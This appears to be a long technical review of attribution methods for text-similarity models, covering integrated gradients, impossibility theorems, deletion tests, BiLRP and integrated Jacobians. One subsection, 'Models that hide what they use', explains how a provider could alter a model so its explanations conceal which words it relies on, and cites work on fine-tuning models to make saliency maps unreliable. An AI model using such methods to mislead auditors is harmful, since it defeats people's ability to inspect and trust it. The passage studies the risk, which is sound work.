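Further axioms can single out the straight-line path. Sundararajan and colleagues relied on symmetry in 2017, but other researchers later found counterexamples to their argument. The newer paper repairs the argument by also requiring that the scores stay the same when an input's units or zero point change.

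We still have to choose a reference. If the path to "not good" starts from "good" instead of an empty text, "good" doesn't change and scores 0, while "not" scores 2, the full rise in similarity with "bad" from −1 to 1. These scores explain why "not good" is closer to "bad" than "good" is, rather than why it is close to "bad" at all.

The axioms also don't determine the layer at which the path starts. As the example with "poorly" showed, a word can lower the similarity in one layer's matrix but not in another's, even though both matrices add up to the same score. Each matrix can be correct about the vectors at its own layer, but a reader who treats the rows as the words in the sentence gets two different explanations.

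### A word can score zero and still matter

On the straight path, the attribution to "good" paired with "bad" is 0, yet deleting "good" lowers the similarity from 1 to 0. Deleting "not" instead lowers it to −1.

| Word | Pair score with "bad" | Change from adding the word to an empty text | Change from adding the word last |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| good | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The last column also shows how much the similarity falls when someone deletes the word and leaves the rest of the text the same. The pair score measures how much of the change from the reference to the full text came from this word when all the words change together.

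In this example, the pair score is the average of the other two columns, which cancel out for "good". Both numbers are correct, but the 0 doesn't mean that the model ignores "good". The effects of deletion add up to 3, so they can't be read as shares of the score.

Readers can also misread a non-zero score as evidence that a token is related to the texts' similarity. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that many attribution methods, including integrated gradients, give non-zero scores to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with what the model is predicting. Suppose one input is the true similarity plus some noise, and a second input is the noise alone. A model can get the right answer by subtracting the second from the first. If the true similarity is 2 and the noise is 1, the inputs are 3 and 1, and integrated gradients with a reference of zero give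 them 3 and −1.

The −1 is faithful, since the model uses the second input. But it isn't evidence that the texts differ, because the second input contains no information about their similarity.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; final version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024). If an attribution method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are, and the model comes from a "moderately rich" class, a condition that neural networks easily meet, then using the scores to infer how the model behaves can be no better than random guessing. This applies to several common uses of attributions, including describing how the model responds near a given input and finding out whether it relies on spurious features.

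A model with one input shows the main idea. Let the reference be 0 and the real input be 1, and compare two possible models:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 3x − 2x²

f and g both output 0 at the reference and 1 at the real input, so completeness requires the input's attribution to be 1 in each. But the slope at the real input is 1 for f and −1 for g. Lowering the input to 0.9 reduces f's output to 0.9 and raises g's to 1.08.

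Suppose someone sees only the score and has to say whether a small increase in the input would raise the output. The score is 1 for both models, so the probability p of answering "yes" must be the same for both. The answer is then right for f with probability p and for g with probability 1 − p, which gives an average accuracy of 1/2, the same as a coin flip.

No attribution method can avoid this ambiguity while keeping the axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that if a model depends on only one of its inputs, completeness and sensitivity require that input's score to equal the model's output minus its output at the baseline. Linearity extends this to sums of such models, so the same ambiguity can occur for any input in a longer text.

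This can also happen in a pair attribution matrix, because a token's share of the embedding, like the score here, can stay the same while the slope at the real input changes sign.

The theorem shows that the scores can't separate all the models in a rich class, but that doesn't make them misleading for every model. They still correctly describe how the output changed along the chosen path, and if someone knew in advance that the model was linear, a score of 1 would determine the slope. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that aren't complete. The plain gradient, for example, tells f and g apart, although it has other problems, such as saturation.

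Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, a developer who wants to know whether "preparing" matters to a match can replace it with several other verbs and compare the cosines. This needs no gradients and is often more reliable than a complex attribution method, but the developer has to know what to ask. They can use a matrix to help choose which words to try.

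### How much the theorem matters in practice

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) summarises the theorem as showing that a linear explanation can't capture a highly non-linear model, and calls this unsurprising. That summary understates how easily the problem arises, since the model g above has only one gentle bend.

The paper's own result is more pessimistic: standard attributions fail even for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. The paper proposes scoring groups of inputs instead of individual ones. If "not good" counts as one unit, its score with "bad" is 1, and deleting it lowers the similarity by 1. The score and the drop in similarity have to match here because the phrase is the whole text. In a longer sentence, a phrase's score could still differ from the effect of deleting it.

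How well the scores describe local behaviour depends on how strongly the model curves. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that for a smooth model, any complete, sensitive and linear attribution equals the slope at a chosen point times the distance from the reference, plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, the upper bound on the remainder shrinks as the curvature decreases. Both f and g get a score of 1, but f has a slope term of 1 and no remainder, while g has a slope term of −1 and a remainder of 2.

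They see this as a reason to drop some of the axioms, which they consider too restrictive. Their alternative keeps linearity and builds the attribution from simple functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. One version scores each input by averaging the model's output over all possible values of the other inputs. For x + y at (1, 1), with both inputs ranging from 0 to 1, each input scores 1.5. The scores add up to 3 although the output is 2, so they no longer split the output between the inputs.

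Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, also conclude that the model has to be fairly simple. They start with all the functions the model could be and keep those that give the observed output for the input. They then discard the ones that would have produced a different explanation. An explanation counts as informative if discarding them makes the set less complex. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which roughly measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise.

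A gradient is uninformative by this standard if the model could be any differentiable function. It becomes informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods would be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns the right to an explanation.

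Their analysis covers tabular data and the raw gradient at one point. Integrated gradients use gradients from the whole path, which can't be computed from the gradient at one point, so the proof doesn't automatically apply to them. But the suggested remedy would make sense for similarity models too. A developer could check whether the matrix stays roughly the same when someone rewords a sentence slightly.

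When inputs are strongly correlated, retraining may produce an equally good model that relies on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of the inputs can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs, not that the attributions add up to the score. Averaging over many trained models gives correlated inputs equal credit, but then the ranking no longer separates them.

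Despite this, a matrix can still be faithful to one encoder. The problem is more serious for general claims, such as that similarity models rely on nouns more than verbs, if the evidence comes from a single training run.

*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a practical reply to all of these results. It uses the term "explainability perfectionism" for the view that people shouldn't rely on explanation methods until researchers have defined perfectly what the methods measure. The article accepts many of the criticisms, but mostly as guidance for future research. This position is reasonable for a developer who is looking for bugs and can test each suspicion by rerunning the model. It is less convincing for someone who has only the explanation, such as a person who wants to contest a decision but has no access to the model.

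### Slopes at points that aren't text

The attributions also depend on how the model behaves at points between the reference and the real text. Sanyal and Ren questioned whether gradients at these points are faithful, because the points don't represent text.

The invented encoder shows how much this can matter. Suppose its embedding has an extra term:

3 × good × not × (not − good)

In a real text, each word is either present (1) or absent (0). If "good" or "not" is absent, the product is zero, and if both are present, the difference in brackets is zero. The extra term therefore never changes the embedding of a real text, so the two encoders give the same similarity for every pair of real texts.

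But their matrices differ. Halfway along a path, the inputs take values between 0 and 1, where the extra term has slopes. Its average slope on the way to "not good" is −1 for "good" and 1 for "not". This changes the share of "good" from 0 to −1 and the share of "not" from −1 to 0. The pair "good" and "bad" now scores 1 instead of 0, and "not" and "bad" scores 0 instead of 1. Both matrices add up to 1, and no experiment with real texts could distinguish the two encoders. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to models that agree on every possible input, including inputs that aren't text.

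Real models can also behave strangely along the path. *Jacobian Scopes* (January 2026) examined this in language models that predict the next word, using a reference of zero. In one example, the model predicted "liberal", and a plain gradient highlighted "Columbia", while integrated gradients gave disproportionately high scores to the first few tokens.

The researchers traced this to points very close to the reference, where the input was almost empty. The main effect there was the attention sink, the tendency of language models to direct a lot of attention to the first tokens, whatever they are. The slopes at these points were also large, so these points dominated the average. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the steepest slopes.

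The researchers then tested six models on two tasks, predicting the last word of a story passage and of a translation. They replaced the highest-scored tokens with zeros and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell, where a larger fall suggests that the method had found tokens that mattered. The table gives the fall for some of the models:

| Model and task | Random tokens | Integrated gradients | Input times gradient | Best new method |
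|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| Gemma-3 1B, stories | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, stories | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.20 |

Integrated gradients did much worse than the simpler method in some models, equally well in others, and best of all the methods for Gemma-3 4B on translation. But when the researchers changed the test to use padding instead of zeros, integrated gradients scored 0.42 on that same task, below the best new method's 0.48.

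The study is a better test of the path than of completeness because the researchers scored each token by the length of its attribution vector instead of the sum of the vector's entries. Taking the length discards the signs, so the token scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

The results also may not carry over to similarity models. When Randl and colleagues tested two search encoders, integrated gradients with a zero reference did far better than multiplying the inputs by their gradients. The problem seems most likely to affect embedding models built from next-token predictors, such as the Qwen3 models, because they may have attention sinks too.

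### Models that hide what they use

Someone could also use the path to manipulate the scores. If the extra term in the invented encoder is ten times as large, then in the comparison with "bad", "good" scores 10 and "not" scores −9. The encoder still gives the same similarity for every pair of texts, and the scores still add up to 1. A company that wanted to hide its search model's reliance on a word could in principle shift that word's score to other words, and checking the total wouldn't reveal it.

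Researchers have demonstrated related attacks on other explanations. Saliency maps show how important each part of an image is, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau describe earlier work that fine-tuned a model specifically to make its maps unreliable. Günther and colleagues cite several studies in which a dishonest provider could manipulate explanations, and another that found explanations hard to audit afterwards. The 2023 paper in which Möller and colleagues called their scores provably correct also warned that gradients can be adversarially misleading.

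These attacks require altering the model, so they matter more when a company both trains a model and explains the model's decisions than when a researcher studies an encoder that nobody had a reason to tamper with.

### The developers' later view

In the 2025 revision of their paper on CLIP, Moeller and colleagues no longer treat adding up to the score as proof of faithfulness. They write that integrated gradients and Shapley values can provide a form of theoretical guarantee, but that Bilodeau and colleagues have challenged this. They add that their own scores "should not be regarded as guaranteed robust and faithful explanations".

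They advise caution because the scores are approximate, the paths start from intermediate layers, and the impossibility theorem limits what anyone can infer from such scores.

Only the first reason is specific to the newer method. Most of the exact matrices from 2023 also start from intermediate layers, and the ambiguity behind the theorem remains even when the total is exact.

Moeller and colleagues still consider the scores useful because, in their experiments, the scores matched words in captions with the right parts of images. They urge particular caution about counterfactual conclusions, such as inferring from a token's high score that removing the token would lower the similarity.

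## What happens when attributions are put to the test?

Anyone who can run a model can test an attribution by removing a high-scoring token and checking whether the similarity falls. Most tests of attributions repeat this experiment over many texts. Others use a model trained on a task so simple that researchers know in advance which words should matter.

### Deleting and inserting tokens

A deletion test removes tokens in order of their scores, starting with the highest, and records the output after each step. Suppose two methods rank the three tokens of a short text differently, and the model gives these similarities:

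| Tokens removed | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The average approximates the area under the curve of similarity against tokens removed. Method A has the smaller area because the tokens it ranks first matter more to the model. An insertion test starts with an empty text and adds the highest-scored tokens first, so a larger area is better. The area depends on the model and the texts, so it means little unless it is compared with another, usually the area for a random order of tokens.

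Deletion shows which tokens are needed for a high similarity score and insertion shows which are enough to produce one, so the two tests can give different results. If a text mentions "food" twice, deleting one copy may change the score little, even though either copy alone would be enough for a high score.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases in classifiers that judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. Because a pair of phrases covers more words than a single token, they had every method remove the same number of tokens. Single-token scores were best at finding words whose removal changed the predicted label, while pairs of phrases were best at finding words that preserved the label on their own. These classifiers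 aren't bi-encoders, but a pair attribution matrix raises the same problem of comparing explanations of different sizes.

Deleting tokens from one text also can't show whether an attribution matrix assigns the right values to token pairs, because the order of deletion depends only on each token's total attribution.

Testing the pairs requires changing both texts. Suppose the English and German sentences about a dog and a cat have a similarity of 0.8, and deleting either "dog" or "Hund" lowers it to 0.5. If the model matched these two words with each other, deleting both should lower the similarity only slightly further, perhaps to 0.45. The joint effect is then 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.25. If each word matched something else, deleting both might lower the similarity to 0.2, which gives a joint effect of 0. Baniecki and colleagues hid parts of both inputs together to test FIXLIP, but the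 deletion and insertion tests below change one input at a time.

### A model that counts shared nouns

Nobody knows the correct matrix for ordinary similarity data, so Vasileiou and Eberle used their noun-counting model, a BERT-based bi-encoder that predicts how many nouns, including names, two sentences share. If the model works as intended, the correct matrix marks each pair of identical nouns and nothing else.

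They used cosine similarity to compare this matrix with the matrices from three methods. The average similarity was 0.81 for BiLRP, which passes the score back through the layers by fixed rules. It was 0.67 for products of the token embeddings and 0.62 for Hessian × Product, which uses the slopes at a single point. The experiment didn't include integrated Jacobians.

The 0.67 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a table can score about as high without showing which words the model counts. Suppose two sentences share four words, two of which are nouns, and the correct matrix marks only the nouns. A table that marks all four matches equally has a cosine of 2 / (√2 × √4) = 0.71 with that matrix. The token embeddings behaved much like this table.

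Hessian × Product was more selective about nouns but also gave some pairs large negative scores, which count against it in this comparison. A measure based only on the highest-scored pairs might have ranked it above the token embeddings.

The known answer isn't fully certain either, because the model sometimes miscounts. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true counts on the training pairs and 0.89 on the test pairs. Its mean squared error rose from 0.21 in training to 0.87 in testing, a typical test error of almost one noun. When the model miscounts, it must have done something other than match identical nouns, so a faithful explanation would differ from the supposedly correct one.

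A good result on an artificial task also may not carry over to other models. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) discusses earlier work that planted artificial clues in real datasets and checked whether attribution methods found them. That work concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. BiLRP's success with a noun counter is therefore good evidence that it can find the right pairs, but weaker evidence that it does so in a search engine.

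### Rebuilding a sentence from its top-scored tokens

Vasileiou and Eberle also ran an insertion test on real similarity models. They added up each token's pair scores, replaced every token in the sentence with a mask token or another filler, and put the original tokens back in steps of 4%, highest totals first. At each step they measured the distance between the embeddings of the partial and full sentences. A small area under the curve of these distances means that the first tokens restored recovered most of the embedding.

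The table gives the average area for the test pairs of the STS benchmark. SBERT and SGPT were trained for similarity, while BERT and its multilingual version were not.

| Model | Random order | Token embeddings | Hessian × Product | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 |
| Multilingual BERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 |
| SBERT | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 |
| SGPT | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 |

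BiLRP had the smallest area for every model, and the differences were statistically significant. Its advantage over random order ranged from 24% for BERT to 7% for SGPT. The other two methods stayed within 7% of random order and sometimes did worse. Results were similar on a set of 100 biomedical sentence pairs.

However, the distance in this test doesn't involve the other sentence. Suppose one sentence mentions a cook and a car, and the other is only about cooking. "Car" may be important for the first sentence's embedding without contributing to the similarity. A method that correctly gave it a low score would do worse on the test. The test shows that BiLRP finds tokens that shape the embedding, which isn't quite the same as finding the tokens that make two texts similar.

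A check of the totals gave a similar result. For 300 samples explained with SBERT, the summed Hessian × Product scores had no clear relation to the model's output, while the summed BiLRP scores rose with it. A badly wrong total may therefore be a useful warning sign.

### Integrated Jacobians on images and captions

Moeller and colleagues made the closest direct comparison between integrated Jacobians and embedding products, using CLIP. They removed or inserted the highest-scored image patches while keeping the caption unchanged, then did the same with the caption's tokens.

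They compared five methods. Two multiply each caption token's vector with each patch's vector, as in a token table, using either the models' final output or a late hidden layer. Interaction-CAM is integrated Jacobians with a single step. InteractionLIME hides random parts of both inputs 1,000 times and fits a simple model to the resulting similarities.

The table gives the areas for a CLIP model that first learned from the LAION image collection and then received further training on COCO, a set of captioned photographs:

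| Method | Image deletion (lower is better) | Image insertion (higher is better) | Text deletion (lower is better) | Text insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 65.9 | 113.4 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Interaction-CAM | 91.4 | 80.2 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Output-embedding products | 101.4 | 69.0 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Hidden-layer products | 88.9 | 87.5 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| InteractionLIME | 83.4 | 86.5 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
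| Random order | 85.0 | 85.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

On images, only integrated Jacobians did much better than random order. The products of output embeddings did clearly worse than random order, so the patches they ranked highest mattered less to the similarity than patches picked at random. The pattern was the same with OpenAI's original CLIP model, with 16.3 for integrated Jacobians, 20.5 for random order and 24.0 for the products of output embeddings.

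Embedding products might not do as badly on text pairs. These CLIP models take the image embedding from one special position, so the patches' final vectors don't enter the score directly, whereas in a text encoder with mean pooling, every token's final vector contributes directly.

On captions, InteractionLIME was slightly better than integrated Jacobians for the LAION model and about equal for OpenAI's. Moeller and colleagues suspect that 1,000 samples are enough for a caption of about ten tokens but not for an image of about 200 patches. Like FIXLIP, InteractionLIME has an advantage in this kind of test because it learns from partly hidden inputs. But the researchers had to rebuild it without the original code and found it sensitive to its settings, so a better-tuned version might do well on images too.

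The integrated Jacobians used 50 steps and started at the second-to-last layer. They succeeded in a test that removes patches and words, which suggests that, at least in CLIP, the positions in that layer still correspond fairly well to the original inputs.

### When deletion creates unnatural inputs

All these tests share a weakness, because a sentence with half its words masked is unlike the model's normal input. If the similarity drops, the missing words may have mattered, or the unusual input may have caused the drop. Madsen and colleagues point out that training with masks usually hides only 12% or 15% of a text, while a deletion test hides up to 100%. Later training on a specific task can also undo what a model learned about masks.

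One remedy is to remove the supposedly important words from the training data and retrain the model. If its accuracy falls more than it does after removing random words, the supposedly important words probably carried useful information. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and it tests a new model instead of the one that produced the explanation. The pattern of missing words can also reveal the correct label. And if a text contains the same information twice, the new model can learn to use the remaining copy, which makes a faithful explanation look wrong.

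Madsen and colleagues instead prepare the model for masking before the test. During training, they hide between 0% and 100% of the words in half of the examples. They tried this with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on 16 classification datasets and found no loss of accuracy on ordinary text. When they masked every word, normally trained models did worse than a program that always guesses the most common label. The specially trained models did about as well as that program, which is all one can expect when every word is hidden.

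They then masked the highest-scored tokens in steps, recalculating the scores after each step because hiding one word can make another more important. The table gives the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, in percent. Higher is better, and a negative value means worse than random.

| Method | Film reviews | Artificial reasoning task |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | −3.7 | 19.7 |
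| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Masking one token at a time | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Integrated gradients did far better than the simpler gradient method. They did much worse than the masking methods on film reviews but matched them on the reasoning task. The masking methods have an advantage in a test that also uses masks, and training with masks also makes them more reliable.

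A developer could probably train an embedding model in the same way, with some words hidden. But a company would have to replace its existing search model to benefit, as it would to use the exact versions of integrated Jacobians.

### Swapping one object for another

Another way to avoid unnatural inputs is to replace a word with another that also makes sense. Moeller and colleagues changed one object in each caption, as one might change "a dog on a sofa" to "a cat on a sofa", and left the image unchanged. They checked whether this lowered both the similarity and the score linking the object's name to its place in the image.

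In a small set of COCO captions changed by hand, the similarity fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the object's score. In a larger set with automatically generated captions, the similarity fell in 89.1% of cases but the object's score in only 74.1%. So in at least 15% of the larger set, the similarity score reflected the worse caption, but the attribution for the swapped object didn't.

This is still fairly strong evidence that the scores respond to a real change in the right place, and both captions are ordinary sentences. But the researchers didn't run the competing methods on this test, so a much simpler method might do as well. They also counted only the direction of each change, so a score that fell slightly when the similarity dropped sharply would pass.

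### Agreement with people

Moeller and colleagues also compared the scores with boxes people had drawn around objects in the images. A method succeeded if the patch with the highest score for a word such as "clock" was inside the clock's box. On about 3,500 image–caption pairs from COCO, integrated Jacobians succeeded 79.0% of the time with OpenAI's model. Interaction-CAM reached 54.6%, InteractionLIME 34.9% and the output-embedding products 21.4%.

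These figures measure plausibility, because the boxes show where people see the object, not what the model used. A model might recognise a tennis racket partly by the court around it. A faithful explanation would then highlight the court and score lower on this test. This is a realistic possibility, since about half of the worst disagreements in three CLIP models involved scenes such as bathrooms and offices, where certain objects usually appear together.

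The result also depends on how good the model is. When the researchers trained the LAION model further on COCO, the success rate of the same attribution method rose from 63.3% to 83.2%. A low rate can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it correctly shows that the model relies on the wrong part of the image. Comparing methods on the same model removes some of this ambiguity, but only if the model connects most words with the right objects.

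Plausible explanations can still do well in tests of faithfulness. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, asked GPT-4 to name the words that best supported the topic of a newsgroup post. They then replaced the highest-ranked words with padding and measured how much the probability of a BERT classifier's prediction fell. After removal of the words that integrated gradients ranked highest, the probability was on average 38% of its original value. With GPT-4's words it was 4%, and with the words chosen by Shapley values it was 0.3%. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the mean change in the logarithm.)

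GPT-4 received only the text and the topic, so it would have given the same answer for any classifier that predicted that topic. A good guess about the task can therefore score as well on a deletion test as an explanation derived from the classifier. The test is more informative when the classifier makes a mistake or relies on an irrelevant clue, because a sensible guess is then likely to fail.

Integrated gradients did poorly here, slightly worse than multiplying the input by its gradient, but did much better in the tests by Madsen and colleagues and by Randl and colleagues. The choice of reference input or the kind of model may explain some of these differences.

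### Replacing words in a model's reasoning

*Is Reasoning Always Useful?*, the September 2026 study of an embedding model that reasons before it embeds a query, also examines why this reasoning sometimes makes search results worse. For each query q, the measure of success is the margin between the correct result t⁺ and the most similar wrong one t⁻:

M(q) = s(q, t⁺) − s(q, t⁻)

where s is the cosine. If the reasoning describes something that both results have in common, both similarities can rise while the margin stays the same or shrinks. In one example, the query concerned poverty in Mississippi, and the influential words in the reasoning described that topic. This didn't help the model to choose between two charts on the subject.

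The researchers used integrated gradients to score the reasoning tokens once for each result, and picked the tokens that were among the top five for both. They then replaced these tokens' input vectors with the padding vector and ran the model again, keeping everything else the same, including the token positions and the embeddings of the results.

The margin rose by 0.0027 on average, and the similarity with the wrong result fell by 0.0018. Both confidence intervals excluded zero. The effect is small in absolute terms, but the rise in the margin is about half the size of the average improvement from the reasoning as a whole, which was 0.0056.

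By these numbers, the similarity with the correct result rose by about 0.0009. This is surprising if the tokens supported both results, because removing them should have lowered both similarities. The researchers ranked tokens by the absolute size of their scores, so some of the replaced tokens may have had negative scores, which could explain the rise. Another possible reason is that a token's score doesn't generally equal the effect of removing it.

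The main weakness is that the researchers don't describe a control in which they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. They compared the altered reasoning with the original, so the improvement might come from weakening the reasoning in general rather than from finding the right tokens. They ran the replacement on only one model and write that stronger causal claims would require further tests, such as keeping only the selected tokens or generating new reasoning without them.

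### Rewriting search queries

In February 2026, Garouani and Mothe used attributions as hints for rewriting search queries. They instructed the language model, Mistral 7B, to keep the high-scored words and clarify the low-scored ones. They didn't change the search model.

They tried this with two search models on collections of medical, financial and scientific texts. The table shows the ranking quality of the top ten results, on a scale from 0 to 1:

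| Search model and collection | Original query | Rewritten without scores | Rewritten with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLADE, medical | 0.335 | 0.298 | 0.364 |
| SPLADE, financial | 0.341 | 0.288 | 0.337 |
| SPLADE, scientific | 0.677 | 0.660 | 0.696 |
| TCT-ColBERT, medical | 0.390 | 0.339 | 0.394 |
| TCT-ColBERT, financial | 0.356 | 0.324 | 0.366 |
| TCT-ColBERT, scientific | 0.577 | 0.598 | 0.636 |

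Rewriting with the scores was better than rewriting without them in all six cases, by 5% to 22%. The gains over the original query were mostly much smaller, and in one case the query rewritten with the scores did slightly worse than the original. Rewriting without the scores usually made the query worse, so much of the scores' benefit came from preventing that damage.

The 0.577 in the last row is probably a copying error. For the original queries, the paper reports the same value for this measure as for mean average precision at every cutoff, although the two measures differ for the other versions of the query. Mean average precision in this row improves from 0.577 to 0.592, or 2.6%, compared with the 10% that the paper reports as its largest gain for this search model.

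The experiment also doesn't show that the scores have to be accurate. A list of words with numbers attached may just make the language model more careful about changing the query. Garouani and Mothe could have tested this by shuffling the scores among the words, or by replacing them with a simple measure of how rare each word is. If the shuffled scores helped just as much, the benefit wouldn't come from information about what the search model relies on. Even if the scores are accurate, the experiment would establish only that they are useful for this task, since a rough guess might also help a user write a better query.

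### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to compare integrated Jacobians, BiLRP and token cosines on the same pairs of texts, so anyone choosing between them has to rely on experiments that used different models and measures. Opitz and colleagues present integrated Jacobians and BiLRP as the two lines of work that attribute text similarity to pairs of tokens, and treat token alignment as a separate approach.

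Those experiments share one point of comparison, because Hessian × Product and Interaction-CAM are essentially the same calculation, starting from different layers. BiLRP did better than Hessian × Product on text, and integrated Jacobians did better than Interaction-CAM on images and captions. BiLRP and integrated Jacobians therefore both improve on using the slopes at a single point, but these results don't show which improves on it more.

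The noun-counting model would suit a direct test, because all three methods can run on it and the right word pairs are largely known. A second test could delete words from both sentences of ordinary sentence pairs and compare the joint effects with the word-pair scores. Each method should explain the same trained model, and integrated Jacobians should start from more than one layer.

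## What have attributions shown about how models judge similarity?

Researchers have used pair scores to look for patterns across thousands of texts that a cosine doesn't show directly, such as which kinds of words models match and how they treat negation. But a pattern in the scores can come from the attribution method instead of the model. It can also come from the texts, because common types of words appear in many pairs. A finding is more convincing if a different method or a direct test of the cosines agrees with it.

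### A few bright cells or a flat table

In 2023 Möller and colleagues concluded that a few token pairs can dominate a prediction, because the top 5% of pairs came to 77% of the score on average (with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points). Positive and negative scores cancel, so the 77% isn't a share in the usual sense. Suppose a matrix has 20 scores, of which one is 1.2, one is −0.6 and the other eighteen are 0.01, for a total of 0.78. The 1.2 alone is 154% of the total, and the 1.2 and −0.6 together are 77%, so someone who sees only the brightest cell would greatly overestimate the similarity.

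While building XPLAINSIM, the Python toolkit they released in March 2026, Opitz and colleagues found instead that raw matrices tend to be relatively flat, which makes them hard to interpret.

The method may be part of the reason the attribution matrix looks flat. The toolkit explains unmodified models, in which the shared movement away from padding adds about 1 to the total. Spread evenly over 100 cells, that extra 1 would add 0.01 to each, while a cosine of 0.82 would add only 0.0082. Token vectors in the same sentence also resemble each other in the late layers, which makes the rows of the matrix look alike. A flat matrix is therefore weak evidence that a model matches every word with every other word.

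### From a matrix to word links

XPLAINSIM has two ways of thinning a matrix to a short list of links. MaxAlign keeps a pair only if each token is the other's highest-scoring partner. FlowAlign treats a high score as a low cost and looks for the cheapest way to match all the tokens of one sentence with all the tokens of the other. An invented matrix shows the difference:

| | Hund | Katze |
|---|---|---|
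| dog | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| kitten | 0.28 | 0.26 |

"Dog" and "Hund" are each other's best match, so MaxAlign links them. It leaves "kitten" unlinked because the best match for "kitten" is also "Hund". FlowAlign compares the totals of complete matchings. Linking "dog" with "Hund" and "kitten" with "Katze" gives 0.56, and the opposite matching gives 0.53, so FlowAlign finds both correct links.

Opitz and colleagues tested this on translated sentences in which people had marked the corresponding words. The ten language pairs combined English with Bulgarian, Danish, Dutch, Estonian, Hungarian, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Slovene and Spanish. The table gives the F1 agreement between the toolkit's links and the human ones:

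| Multilingual model | MaxAlign | FlowAlign |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R (no similarity training) | 0.114 | 0.494 |
| MPNet | 0.471 | 0.606 |
| MiniLM | 0.507 | 0.632 |
| GTE | 0.566 | 0.637 |
| E5 | 0.591 | 0.638 |

A baseline that follows the diagonal of the matrix, pairing words by their position, scored 0.253. These models are usually trained without labels for corresponding words, so the four similarity models seem to have learned many of the links from whole sentences. With MaxAlign, between 78% and 80% of their links were right, but it found fewer than half of the links that people marked.

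Some of the success is due to FlowAlign, which raised XLM-R's result by 38 points without any change to the model because it links even words whose scores hardly stand out. Opitz and colleagues didn't run FlowAlign on a table of token cosines, which would have shown how much the attributions add. Agreement with human links is also evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. After FlowAlign thins the matrix, the links no longer add up to the similarity score.

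### Nouns, verbs and matching roles

Möller and colleagues labelled the words in their 2023 matrices by part of speech and found that the models focused on nouns and verbs. Vasileiou and Eberle found much the same with BiLRP when they summed the scores for each combination of word classes over the test pairs of the STS benchmark. In SBERT, noun–noun and noun–verb pairs were among the strongest, and verb–verb and noun–adjective pairs also contributed considerably.

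The two methods work differently, so neither is likely to have produced the pattern by itself, but the number of nouns in the texts could have. If four of the ten words in each sentence are nouns, 16 of the 100 word pairs are noun–noun pairs, so their total can be large even if each pair has an ordinary score. Dividing each total by its number of pairs would give a fairer measure.

This objection applies less to grammatical roles. In 2024 Möller and colleagues used a parser to label subjects, predicates, objects and other roles, then counted the combinations of roles among the top 10% of attribution scores for each sentence pair. Pairs of words with the same role were the most common in both the unmodified and the exact model. Subject–subject pairs ranked highest, with about 7% of the top scores.

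A 7% share is close to the most that subject–subject pairs could reach, though the researchers don't consider it large. Two ten-word sentences with one subject each have 100 word pairs, only one of which is subject–subject. The top tenth contains ten pairs, so the subject–subject pair can make up at most 10% of it. A share of 7% would mean that this pair was in the top tenth about 70% of the time.

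Still, a model could produce this result without using grammar. Similar sentences often share a subject, so a model that only matches words would also give subject–subject pairs high scores. The canoe sentences, in which the man and the dog swap roles, would distinguish the two explanations. A model that matches roles should link "man" with "dog", while one that matches words should link "man" with "man". Möller and colleagues note that their result agrees with earlier experiments on artificial sentences, which also found that the participants in an event matter a great deal.

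The two models differed more on pairs of words with different grammatical roles. Subject–predicate pairs were the most common of these in the unmodified model but ranked only fourteenth among all combinations in the exact one, which had more subject–object pairs. The models differ in both training and attribution method, so it isn't clear which is responsible.

### Separators and repeated words

BiLRP also revealed matches that have nothing to do with meaning. BERT adds a separator token to the end of every text. When Vasileiou and Eberle averaged the token vectors of ordinary BERT, the strongest match was between the two separators, ahead of noun–noun pairs. Any two texts can share this match, so it can raise the similarity of unrelated sentences.

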